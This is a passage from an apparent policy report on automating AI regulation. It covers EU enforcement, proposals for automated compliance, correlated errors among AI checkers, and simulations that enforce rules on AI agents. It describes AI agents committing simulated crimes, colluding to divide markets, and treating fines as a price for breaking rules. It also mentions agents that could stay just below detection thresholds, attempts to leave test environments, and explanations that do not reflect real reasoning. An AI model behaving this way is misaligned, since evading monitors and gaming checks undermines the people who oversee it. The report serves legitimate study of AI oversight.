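| Testing models | Run the same test on each new version | Whether the result shows a serious systemic risk |
| Handling complaints | Group duplicates and route each complaint to a team | Whether to investigate |
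| Correcting and punishing | Track deadlines and calculate the maximum fine | Whether to order a recall, and how large a fine is fair |

Reports would be the easiest place to start. The Commission can specify what information it wants, and the July regulation lets it set technical standards for sending that information. The regulation also provides for real-time sharing through an API, a connection between two computer systems. A company might, for example, automatically report every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment. But the regulation only governs how companies send information, so the Commission would still have to show under Article 91 that it needed the information to assess compliance. Companies might also object to a permanent feed from their laboratories.

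The Office could also automate tests by sending each model thousands of prompts through an API and scoring the answers. The July regulation lets it demand a connection fast enough for this. Testing one more model would cost little, but somebody would have to check the failures. If the scoring program wrongly failed 1% of answers, a test of 10,000 prompts on 50 models would produce up to 5,000 false alarms. Article 92 is also an awkward basis for continuous testing. The Office must consult the Board first, and it must either lack sufficient information or have a systemic risk to investigate. Each request for access must also give reasons and a deadline. One decision might cover several versions of a model, but a company could challenge that in court.

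A program could easily detect when a provider misses a deadline, and failing to answer a request can itself lead to a fine. The Act protects providers better than MiDAS protected claimants, because the Commission must find that the provider was at least negligent and hear its side before fining it.

The tools that the Commission announced in August are much simpler. People can use them to complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, and employees can report violations confidentially. A separate Commission channel takes complaints from downstream providers, which are companies that build products on someone else's model. All of these collect reports from people, and the Commission did not announce any software to sort the complaints, test models automatically or judge whether a provider had complied. Sorting looks like a reasonable first use of automation, provided someone reads a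 sample of the complaints the software ranks lowest, because a whistleblower's short, vague message might be the most important one.

### Other countries have less power to act

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own had rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had rules or guidance in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

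Few jurisdictions have created a new regulator for AI. Of the bodies Schwab and colleagues identified, four in five had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so they mostly deal with businesses they already supervised, which tend to use AI rather than build it. Almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study imposed binding evaluation duties on model developers. The study excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

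These circumstances make it attractive to build one automated test and let every country use the results. A developer can sell the same model everywhere, and Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument that companies can satisfy different countries mainly by changing the paperwork. As long as each country received the same version of the model with the same safety filters, a test result would therefore be easier to reuse across countries than a compliance document, and adding another country would cost almost nothing.

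The legal consequences would still differ. If a shared test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a country with only an evaluation institute could publish a warning. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI is capable of, so many authorities would have to wait until somebody misused the model before they could act. The EU could not order a company to reduce the risk based on a foreign result alone, because Article 93 requires an evaluation under Article 92 first. The Office would have to repeat the test or appoint the foreign testers as its independent experts.

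The maintainers of a shared test could also change the rule in practice for every country that relied on it by changing the pass mark, much as Major League Baseball changed the strike zone by choosing the percentages of a batter's height that define it. A mistake in the test would affect all of those countries too, whereas separate tests might have caught it. Countries could limit these risks by sharing the software but setting their own thresholds and keeping a few tests of their own. They would also need access to the underlying answers, because a country that receives only "pass" or "fail" has to trust whoever ran the test. Those answers may contain trade secrets that the Commission has a duty to protect.

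### Who can overrule the Office

A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions under the Act in the EU courts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* shows. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, as well as check whether it was lawful. An appeal doesn't suspend a decision unless the judges order it. A company whose model the Commission wrongly kept off the market could also sue for damages, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, and the model might be obsolete by the time it won.

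The Office's advisers have less power. The Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, but the Board has no veto. The Scientific Panel can alert the Office to a systemic risk but cannot compel it to test the model. A provider can object to an outside expert who is not independent, but the Commission decides whether to dismiss that expert.

The Commission's political leaders can restrain the Office because it is one of their departments, not an independent agency. They may want to do so for reasons such as trade relations with the United States. Anton Leicht, a critic of the Act whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Political pressure in Brussels may be more likely to stop a lawful case from starting than to keep an unlawful enforcement scheme running, as it did in Australia. A company can challenge a fine in court,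 but a customer or whistleblower who thinks the Office should have opened a case would find it much harder to get a judge to intervene.

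## Proposals for AI to do the compliance work and the regulator's work

The AI Office has too few staff to read companies' reports and test their models, and companies need lawyers and engineers to write the reports and run their own tests. Several legal scholars expect AI to take over much of the work on both sides. The two changes depend on each other, because making reports cheaper to produce is of little use if nobody can check them.

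### AI as a company's compliance department

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) predicts that AI agents will eventually do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. Some of these tasks are technical, such as attacking a new model to find its weaknesses, running safety tests and protecting the model's weights from theft. Others are legal or clerical, such as following changes in the law, turning them into company procedures, filing transparency reports and answering regulators' letters.

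The savings would matter most to small companies. In *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a podcast interview, Frazier said that updating a privacy policy might cost a start-up $5,000 in legal fees, when the average start-up spends about $55,000 a month in total. Lawmakers often spare small companies by regulating only models trained with more than a set amount of compute. But computing gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross a fixed limit each year. The limit can also miss some harmful products that need little compute, such as manipulative companion chatbots.

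O'Keefe illustrated the possible savings with made-up figures. A test that costs $1 million today might cost $10,000 once AI can run it. If a law required this test for 500 models a year, the cost to developers would fall from $500 million to $5 million. Legislators could keep the same level of safety and let companies keep the savings, or require far more testing at the original cost. Either way, progress in AI would weaken one of the main objections to regulating it.

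In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) goes further and predicts that compliance costs will fall so low that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm's main example is the EU's AI Act, most of whose duties involve paperwork that language models can already do at least in part. But Ohm counts only the work of interpreting a rule and showing compliance, and leaves out what the rule makes a company give up. If a company held back a profitable model to comply, AI could write the report on that decision, but the company would still lose the sales.

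Ohm also describes a German case in which better AI led a court to read a legal duty more broadly. The non-profit LAION compiled links to billions of online images, which developers used to train image generators. German law allows people to copy online material for data mining, but copyright owners can opt out in a "machine readable" way unless the purpose is scientific research. A Hamburg court reasoned that ordinary written terms on a website could count as machine readable because language models can now read them. If other courts follow this reasoning, they may expect more of companies as AI makes compliance cheaper.

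O'Keefe and Frazier expect higher compliance costs to remain after automation than Ohm does. AI agents can't guard a data centre, replace human testers where a law requires them, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a company publishes a model's weights. Ohm accepts that board reviews, public consultations and badly drafted rules will be hard to automate. Ohm also fears that legislators will write laws too complicated for people to follow once they know that software will do the reading. Whoever made the software would then largely decide what those laws meant in practice.

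*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) sketches how such software might work. A program called the Inspector examines an AI system's data, models, logs and documents, and reports any breach to a second program, the Mechanic. The Mechanic repairs the fault, perhaps by correcting errors in a dataset or retraining the model. The Inspector then checks again, and the cycle repeats until it finds no breaches.

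Marino and Lane consider it especially harmful when the Inspector passes a system that breaks the rules, because the Mechanic then leaves the fault alone. The cycle could make this error more likely, since it stops at the first change that the Inspector passes, whether or not that change fixes the fault. They suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector as an outside check. However, a company may have good reasons to withhold some information from an outsider, who might then know too little to tell the Mechanic what to repair.

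### Starting a rule when the tools exist

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an automatability trigger, a clause that delays a regulation until software can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that used more than $10 million of compute in training and that make a person without advanced training in synthetic biology 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. The law would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that a tool existed which

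- wrongly flagged at most 1% of the models outside the law and missed at most 1% of those it covered;
- cost no more than $10,000 per model and was available to every regulated company on fair terms; and
- produced a summary of its analysis that a person could easily review.

The numbers are placeholders, but they would make screening quite practical. If developers submitted 2,000 models a year and 10 were dangerous enough for the law to cover, the tool would probably catch all 10 and wrongly flag about 20 others, for no more than $20 million in fees. A small team could review those 30 models. By contrast, a similar error rate across 10 million agent sessions would produce 100,000 false alarms.

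Proving that the tool is this accurate would be much harder. If testers try it on *n* dangerous models and it misses none, they can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take around 300 models already known to be dangerous, and identifying even one currently takes human experts a lot of work. The secretary could accept weaker evidence, since the clause allows "reasonable discretion", but the start of the law would then depend more on the secretary's judgment than on the stated error rate. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that a malicious developer could use the tool to make a dangerous model, by training the model until the tool rated it as dangerous.

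They intend the trigger as a bargain between people who fear regulation will come too early and people who fear it will never come. Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of their argument, argues that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous. This is plausible for risks that grow with general ability, but less convincing for a specialised biology model, which might become dangerous well before anyone had a cheap and reliable way to test it.

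O'Keefe and Frazier concede in the Lawfare article that an official who disliked the law could refuse to make the finding. AI developers would also escape regulation for as long as nobody built the tool. In the interview with Rozenshtein, O'Keefe replied that competition law would probably forbid developers to agree not to build it, and that other firms could build it on the developers' models or on open ones. Rozenshtein observed that governments sometimes set rules before the technology to meet them exists, as California has done with car emission limits, and leave manufacturers to find a way. Frazier then suggested a fallback date, perhaps 18 months or three years ahead, when the law would apply with or without a tool. This looks essential, because otherwise the people who gain most from delaying the law are also best placed to delay it.

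Under O'Keefe and Frazier's scheme, companies that properly use an approved tool might also face fewer inspections, or a court could presume that they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. In the strongest version, using the tool would rule out a negligence claim against the developer, possibly even by people harmed by a model that the tool had wrongly passed. O'Keefe and Frazier do not discuss who would compensate those people.

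Better treatment also gives companies a reason to satisfy the tool without making their models safer. When Rozenshtein raised the general problem of gaming, Frazier answered that automated compliance offered companies no reward for changing their behaviour. That conflicts with the paper, where fewer inspections and legal protection count as rewards. O'Keefe accepted that people often game measures and thought legislators and regulators would have to choose good ones.

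### What agencies already automate

American agencies have used AI for years to decide where to look for ordinary breaches of the law. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, described several of these tools. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, used one program to flag suspicious company filings and another to look for insider trading by comparing traders who profited with traders who lost money. The Environmental Protection Agency tested a program that chose which facilities to inspect under a waste law, and the program improved detection of violations by 47%.

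When a program chooses where to inspect, a person still has to find the breach, so a false alarm leads to a wasted visit instead of a wrongful fine. The program can also cause inspectors to overlook some offenders. Karanicolas warned that tools trained on past cases may miss new kinds of misconduct, and that contractors or officials could sell their knowledge of what triggers a flag. Contractors' claims of trade secrecy make outside checks harder. According to the report, a human reviewer is not a sufficient safeguard, because human review is not always meaningful.

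Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calls this a 105% increase in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69%. An analyst told FedScoop that some of the growth came from better reporting and from a huge jump in the number of uses that NASA listed. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that 86 of the Department of Homeland Security's 238 uses were for law enforcement, most often in its customs and immigration agencies.

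The agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, so they should report how they test and monitor the system and what appeals they offer. Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of this information. The government had also narrowed the category, from systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome to those that form its "principal basis". Agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine law-enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. Some of the downgraded uses help FBI field offices sort threats. Such a tool may fall outside the stricter rules because an agent makes the final decision, even if the agent never sees the cases the tool ranked lowest.

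Reed and colleagues report that Britain's Mills Review has recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, develop a supervisory system that uses AI agents. Reed and colleagues think continuous supervision of autonomous AI is realistic only with automation. The system would look for problems across the industry as well as within single firms, because a fault in a widely used model might look minor in each firm's records.

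### Deciding what to delegate

Once an agency has such a system, it has to choose which decisions the AI may make. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for an answer in American administrative law, the rules that govern public agencies. Congress creates agencies because it lacks the expertise to regulate every field, and for the same reason it struggles to tell whether an agency is doing what Congress wanted. People who delegate decisions to a more capable AI would face much the same problem.

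Caputo draws five lessons. First, oversight has to leave experts enough freedom to be useful while keeping them to their purpose, since an agency may come to serve an industry or its own interests. Second, delegation should be specific and limited. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be explicit about questions of major importance. Third, procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. Judges who cannot tell whether an agency's science is right can still check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Fourth, the public must be heard, partly because the people a rule affects often know things that officials do not. Fifth, relying on greater expertise can be right, and a Congress that tried to do all its agencies' work would undermine its own role as a representative legislature.

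One of Caputo's examples is the threshold at which a developer must comprehensively evaluate a model's risks. An AI could research and propose the threshold under clear guidance, while an accountable person might keep the final power to accept or reject it.

Suppose a developer has a quick biology test, scored from 0 to 100, and full evaluations of 200 earlier models, 10 of which proved dangerous. The guidance is to catch nearly all dangerous models at a reasonable cost. The AI proposes a full evaluation for any model scoring 60 or more. Among the earlier models, that threshold would have required 30 full evaluations and caught nine of the 10 dangerous models. A threshold of 50 would have caught all 10 but required 60.

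Choosing between the two means deciding whether catching one more dangerous model is worth 30 more evaluations. An AI that submits only the figure of 60 has already made that choice. The accountable person therefore needs to see both options, including the costs and the missed model, and record the reason for choosing one. Outside comments could also improve the decision. A biologist might notice, for example, that the quick test ignores a whole class of toxins. To guard against rubber-stamping, the developer could occasionally send the reviewer a proposal with a deliberate mistake.

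Asking for reasons may work less well with AI than with an agency. Courts can question officials and read their records, but an AI system's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Caputo is hopeful that research on models' internal workings and monitoring of the reasoning they write out as they work could eventually give a stronger guarantee than human agencies offer. For now, a reviewer would do better to rely on evidence they can check separately, such as the results for the 200 earlier models. Caputo calls the framework preliminary and notes that the Supreme Court is reconsidering some of the legal doctrines behind it.

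### When the same model is on both sides

Suppose a developer's model writes its own safety report, a start-up's compliance tool checks the report, and the regulator reads it with a third program, all running on the same model. If the model tends to miss that test results came from runs that crashed halfway, all three programs may accept a report that relies on those results. The developer could also change the regulator's program by updating the model. An ordinary update could make the program more lenient by accident, even if the model had no secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve the developer.

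In the interview with Rozenshtein, O'Keefe said firms would most likely build compliance tools on existing foundation models. Reed and colleagues quote a warning that a change to a shared model can affect many financial firms at once without any one of them seeing the full harm. Together, these points suggest that a developer could influence its own inspector. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warned of vendor capture. Such capture might even make a regulator hesitate to order a dangerous model off the market if the regulator's own checks ran on that model.

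US agencies already depend on a few suppliers. Government Executive counted 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 of Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. An agency that had built its enforcement around Claude would have had to replace it, however well it worked.

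The shared errors that let false alarms survive a second check can also let false claims through. In the worst case that Gorbett and colleagues found, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families and found that it held about as much information as two independent judges, or slightly more. A standard formula shows why extra judges add so little. If the errors of *n* equally reliable judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

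n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2, and a thousand would still be worth less than 2.6.

Shared errors are a particular problem if companies and regulators let their AI systems talk to each other, as O'Keefe and Frazier suggest. A company's AI could ask the regulator's AI whether a plan was lawful and get an answer within seconds. No human official would read the company's documents unless a dispute made them relevant, so that the company could be frank. O'Keefe imagined the company later citing the AI's approval in its defense. But a company could submit hundreds of slightly different plans until one passed, and it might find one quickly if its own AI made the same mistakes as the regulator's. A regulator could limit the number of questions and have officials read a sample, although this would reduce the promised privacy.

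### Keeping the checker independent

A regulator could buy its tools from several suppliers. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest approving compliance tools only when more than one vendor offers them, mainly to keep prices down. Using several suppliers may have little effect on accuracy. When Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models by their internal activity, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, against 8.9% for models from different families. With a second method of reading the models, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a regulator should probably choose the pair that makes the fewest shared mistakes on its own filings, whoever supplies the models. A second supplier is still valuable as a fallback if the first withdraws its model or comes under investigation, but it requires a second contract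 and staff time to settle disagreements between the tools.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found highly correlated errors in forecasts by models from different companies. It suggests that regulators might require a check on diversity where several organisations use AI to assess the same risk. Gorbett and colleagues offer a simple test that doesn't need a list of right answers. A regulator could ask its AI checker whether a training run stayed within a limit and, separately, whether it exceeded the limit. A checker that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them. The test can't catch a checker that gets both questions wrong.

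A publicly owned model would stop developers from changing the regulator's checker through an update. The government could save money by starting from an open model, but it would have to secure, test and update the model, which might still make some of the same errors as commercial models. Skilled staff are also scarce. Brookings found only 160 listings for full-time federal jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Where agencies gave details, contractors had helped to develop 72% of the AI uses in operation. Public ownership would also give ministers more control over the checker, which is a risk if they want to protect a favoured company.

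Officials could instead check a random sample of the filings the software approves. If they read 300 of 10,000 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. At four hours each, this would take 1,200 hours, most of a working year for one person. Up to about 100 bad filings could remain, and the sample would probably miss a single well-hidden violation. For the dozen or so largest developers, officials should therefore read every important filing themselves and use sampling for the rest.

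Software could also help officials choose what to read. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out claims that two models had both wrongly accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of data but only about 0.65 on new kinds. Officials should therefore still choose some of the sample at random, because the detector is most likely to miss new kinds of violation.

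### Why accuracy may not be enough

People may reject an automated regulator even if its decisions are correct. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its use is rightful. A service can perform well without that belief. Social media platforms, for example, gave far more people a way to publish, yet many users questioned why a few companies should set the rules for public speech.

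Agencies have practical reasons to care about this. Karanicolas points out that a tax system depends on most people filing honestly without being forced to. The report also cites the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who argue that agencies justify their power partly by their expertise, so if contractors' tools did the enforcing, Congress could hire the contractors directly and do without the agency. A regulator that lets software make most of its decisions could lose its own experts, and with them its ability to explain or defend those decisions.

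Abiri proposes that bodies the public already recognises, such as legislatures and agencies, should adopt the rules that important AI systems apply. They should publish those rules and the reasons for them in plain language, with a record of every change. People should be able to get an impartial review by a fixed deadline, and a successful challenge should be able to correct the rule as well as the decision. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals had no power to correct the rule. Under these proposals, a small developer whose model had been blocked by an automated regulator would get a reason it could understand and a reviewer who could overturn the decision, and that reviewer should not be another copy of the program that made it.

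If legitimacy is defined by what people believe, then policies that don't deserve it can still count as legitimate. Abiri cites research in China which found that people saw government policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate merely because they took the form of law. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard, had a larger effect. Abiri warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes rules and holds consultations that change nothing. A regulator could guard against this by publishing how many appeals it receives, how many succeed, and which rules it changes as a result.

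## Experiments in which software enforces rules on AI agents

Researchers have begun to test automated enforcement on AI agents in simulations. Software can block a forbidden action before it takes effect, or try to deter breaches by punishing the agent afterwards. Blocking has worked well for actions that software can easily recognise. Punishment has had mixed results, and its effect seems to depend heavily on the goals in the agent's instructions.

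### A town of ten agents

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town with 25 named places and ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. Each simulated hour, every agent could use a set of 39 tools to move, talk, work, vote and so on. Four of the tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Agents earned credits by working and spent them on energy, and an agent that went ten hours without energy died. The researchers chose Grok as the hardest case and modelled the town on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a population of Grok agents turned violent and died out within four days.

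The four studies included 79 runs, each lasting two or three simulated days. In the first study, software in some towns refused any attempt to use the four crime tools. Over three runs it refused 87 attempts, and no crime took place. One of the three protected towns still collapsed because agents ran out of energy. Recording every action in a signed log without refusing any made no clear difference.

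The researchers also tried allowing each crime a limited number of times. The software enforced every limit, but in one run the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. A rule that blocks particular actions therefore has to cover likely substitutes too.

The refusals were almost bound to work, because each crime had its own tool, so the software only had to recognise which tool an agent was using. Agents could still insult or mislead each other in ordinary messages, and the researchers did not measure those harms. They also did not give the agents a way to attack the enforcement software.

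### Why punishment did not stop the main offender

The second study compared refusal with punishment. The researchers rewarded crime to give agents a reason to offend. Intimidating someone, for example, earned the offender 80 points of Influence, which helped to set its wages. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and if the report was proven, the offender lost more Influence than the crime had earned. In one version, the chance that a report was proven matched how often police in New South Wales take legal action, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In another, the signed log proved every valid report.

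| Enforcement | Crimes in five runs | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

An agent called Anchor, whose character description included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", committed about 90% of the crimes. Because of Anchor, punishment appears to increase crime in the totals. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when they could be punished, and fewest when proof was certain. This pattern is consistent with deterrence, but with so few runs it could be chance.

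Victims rarely reported crimes in this study because they had to walk to the police station. In the third study, they could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The log proved 36 of 39 reports, compared with 21 of 50 when proof depended on witnesses. Total crime was also lower with the log (118 vs. 154). However, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

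The penalty may simply have been too small. An offender lost 210 points for a proven report of intimidation. If victims report a third of crimes and every report is proven from the log, the expected penalty is about 0.33 × 210, or 69 points, which is less than the 80 points gained. The expected penalty would have exceeded the gain only if victims had reported more than about 38% of intimidation. An agent that calculated perfectly would therefore have kept offending, so the result does not show that AI agents ignore penalties in general. But Anchor's written reasoning treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty, so a larger penalty might not have worked either. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that deterrence may depend more on the goals in an agent's prompt than on what happens to the agent.

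Experiments with other models also give reasons to doubt that penalties work. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier of printer toner. A regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest of these charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions only stated the requirement, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34% of the time and Gemma 4 31B 48%. Five models still complied every time. When a weak penalty is mentioned, some models seem to treat it as the price of breaking the rule instead of treating the rule as a prohibition.

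Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for memes in *MemeEconomy* and found that agents kept choosing harmful memes at high rates after moderators had removed one. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which small models could contribute to a shared fund. They contributed slightly less when they could punish each other, and at some model sizes the more generous players received more punishment. By contrast, Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a simulation called *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment.

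A regulator that relies on penalties would probably do better to penalize the company running the agent. The town's first three studies included no such company. An operator fined for Anchor's crimes could have rewritten the agent's instructions or switched it off. But a fine comes after the harm, so refusal is preferable where a single breach could be disastrous.

### Telling an agent a rule and blocking a breach

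Many developers simply write their rules into an agent's instructions. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared this with software that checks each action, in studies totalling 5,280 short episodes.

In the main experiment, an AI planner held a confidential file belonging to its company and had to complete a task. Sending the file to a specialist at another company earned 10 points but generally broke the rules unless the planner got approval, which lowered the reward to 9. Keeping the work in-house earned 2 to 10 points, depending on the episode. Four models, from Google, Mistral, OpenAI and DeepSeek, each faced the same 96 scenarios under six conditions.

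| Condition | Violations in 384 episodes | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original restriction | 7 | 359 |
| Software that checks the current permission record | 22 | 358 |
| Software that checks the original restriction | 0 | 367 |

The detailed rule and the stronger software both prevented every violation. Agents given the detailed rule never attempted one, whereas agents facing the stronger software made prohibited attempts in 51 episodes. The software blocked every attempt and let the agent try something else, and in 44 of those episodes the agent then finished the task properly.

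A written rule works only while the agent follows it. When Abdullah X reworded the tasks in a separate study, 1.7% of episodes under the detailed rule ended in a violation, compared with none under the stronger software. It is also hard to predict which wording will work. In the main experiment, adding the file's original restriction to the detailed rule led to seven violations.

Blocking can also fail, because the software may rely on the wrong record. The weaker software checked a permission record that could stop matching the owner's original restriction during ordinary work. All 22 of its failures came from the 96 episodes designed to allow such a mismatch. Like Robodebt, the software correctly applied a test that did not match the actual rule. Eighteen of the failures occurred with DeepSeek's model, and none with two other models, so software that passes its tests with one model may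 fail with another. Most of the experiments described here used small or older models. More capable agents might respond more sensibly to penalties, but they might also find gaps that these models missed.

The experiment can't show that software is better than written rules in general, because the agents received different information in each condition. Zero violations in 384 episodes doesn't prove that a method is safe, because the true violation rate could still be almost 1%. The planner was the only AI making decisions, so the results provide little evidence about how groups of agents behave.

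Another experiment in the set used four active agents, which shared 100 units of computing capacity. Software capped each request at 30 units, whether or not the agents knew the cap. Among agents that needed less than 30 units and were told to maximise everyone's welfare, requests for exactly 30 rose from 2 in 256 when the cap was hidden to 16 in 256 when it was visible. The number fell to zero when agents were told to request only what they needed. Publishing a limit can encourage some agents to request the full amount, even if the software enforces the limit perfectly.

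### Governance graphs

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing groups of agents with a governance graph, a public file that lists the states an agent can be in, the permitted transitions between them, the signals that trigger each transition, and the sanctions that follow. One program watches for the signals, and another carries out only the transitions the file permits.

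Suppose two AI agents run rival firms that both make the same two products. Each could quietly give up one product and leave the other firm close to a monopoly, without the two ever exchanging a message. A graph could respond as follows:

1. Both firms start as Active. The software measures how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each market is.
2. If the figures suggest that the firms have divided the market, a firm moves to Warning, with no financial penalty.
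3. If the division continues, the firm moves to Fined and loses 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it. A firm making $1,000 a round would pay $350, $750 and $1,000.
4. If it still continues, the firm moves to Suspended and cannot produce anything for five rounds.
5. A firm that goes back to making both products can earn credits that reduce its fines and eventually return it to Active.

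In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a graph with these settings on six pairings of models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. They ran the market 90 times under each form of governance. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules, 44% with a written ban and 5.6% with the graph. Unlike the detailed rule in the confidential-file experiment, the written ban had little effect, perhaps because dividing the market was profitable and the ban carried no definite penalty.

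The theory behind the graph is that a penalty deters a profit-seeking agent when

p × S ≥ G,

where p is the chance that the system detects and punishes a breach, S is the cost of the sanction, and G is the gain from the breach. If dividing the market earned a firm an extra $300 and the system caught it half the time, the sanction would have to cost at least $600. The town failed this test for intimidation, since 69 is less than 80.

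A fine matters only to an agent that values what it loses, so Pierucci and colleagues go too far when they argue that the right penalties make compliance rational whatever an agent's internal goals. The firms had instructions to maximise profit, so fines took away what they were pursuing, whereas Anchor's instructions encouraged conflict. Suspension works on either kind of agent because it removes the ability to act. It is a form of prevention, although it takes effect only after several breaches.

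It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Every round, firms under the graph received a notice of their status and advice to diversify, while firms under the written ban received neither. The software and the researchers also used the same kinds of statistics to identify collusion, so an agent that learned to stay just below the thresholds would appear to have stopped colluding. A firm that concentrates on its cheaper product can also resemble one that is dividing the market, so some of the 303 warnings and 427 fines may have been false alarms.

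Results were less impressive in a different market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) set up 18 agents to trade goods and gradually added others that always cheated. Under a system adapted from the governance graph, honest agents earned an average total of 1,288 points over 200 rounds, barely more than the 1,209 they earned with no formal enforcement. Each system was run only once, so that gap could easily be chance. The best system, at 1,556 points, used a neutral mediator that carried out both sides of a trade, so neither party could cheat. The worst, at 685, let agents pay to punish each other, but most left the punishing to others.

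The main attraction of governance graphs is that they might handle many more agents with little extra work. Checking every pair among 1,000 agents for bad interactions would take 499,500 checks. Pierucci and colleagues argue that designers need to verify the graph only once, after which only the monitoring grows with each new agent. However, a larger market can change how much agents gain by cheating, so a penalty that was large enough for two firms may be too small for 20. Designers would probably have to verify the graph again as the market grew.

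### Who runs the enforcer when the agents belong to rivals

When agents belong to competing firms, whoever runs the enforcement software could favour its own agents. The town's fourth study tested this by dividing the ten agents among three organisations. In one arrangement, the organisation that owned Anchor hosted the whole system, so it blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other, each organisation kept and checked its own copy of the record, and an action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it.

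Both arrangements prevented all crime when everyone was honest. The researchers then programmed Anchor's organisation to let its own agents' crimes through, delete the evidence and file false reports against its rivals. As host, it allowed 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 false reports. With the shared record, the same tactics led to no crimes or false convictions.

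The researchers acknowledge that these results followed from the design, but the agents' reactions were less predictable. The researchers had expected the victims of the dishonest host to stop reporting crimes or to strike back. Instead, the two honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation. These agents did nothing effective about a dishonest enforcer, at least over two simulated days, so the firms that own them would have to watch for one themselves.

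Real competitors would have to keep trade secrets out of the shared record, because every organisation holds a copy of every entry. Each organisation can also veto the others' actions, so a dishonest firm could block a rival's legitimate order until it was too late to be useful. The researchers did not test this. The firms would need a trusted outsider to overrule such refusals quickly, but the design was meant to avoid relying on one. They would also have to agree on which actions to forbid.

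Hyland-Wood and colleagues have a stake in the result because they designed the technology behind the shared record. They registered their plans before each study and published their data and code, which makes the experiments easier to check. They accept that a central log works as well as the shared record when its host is honest. A company that polices only its own agents may therefore need only a central log, but outsiders would have to trust the company to keep it honestly.

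## Companies that monitor their own AI, and the auditors they hire

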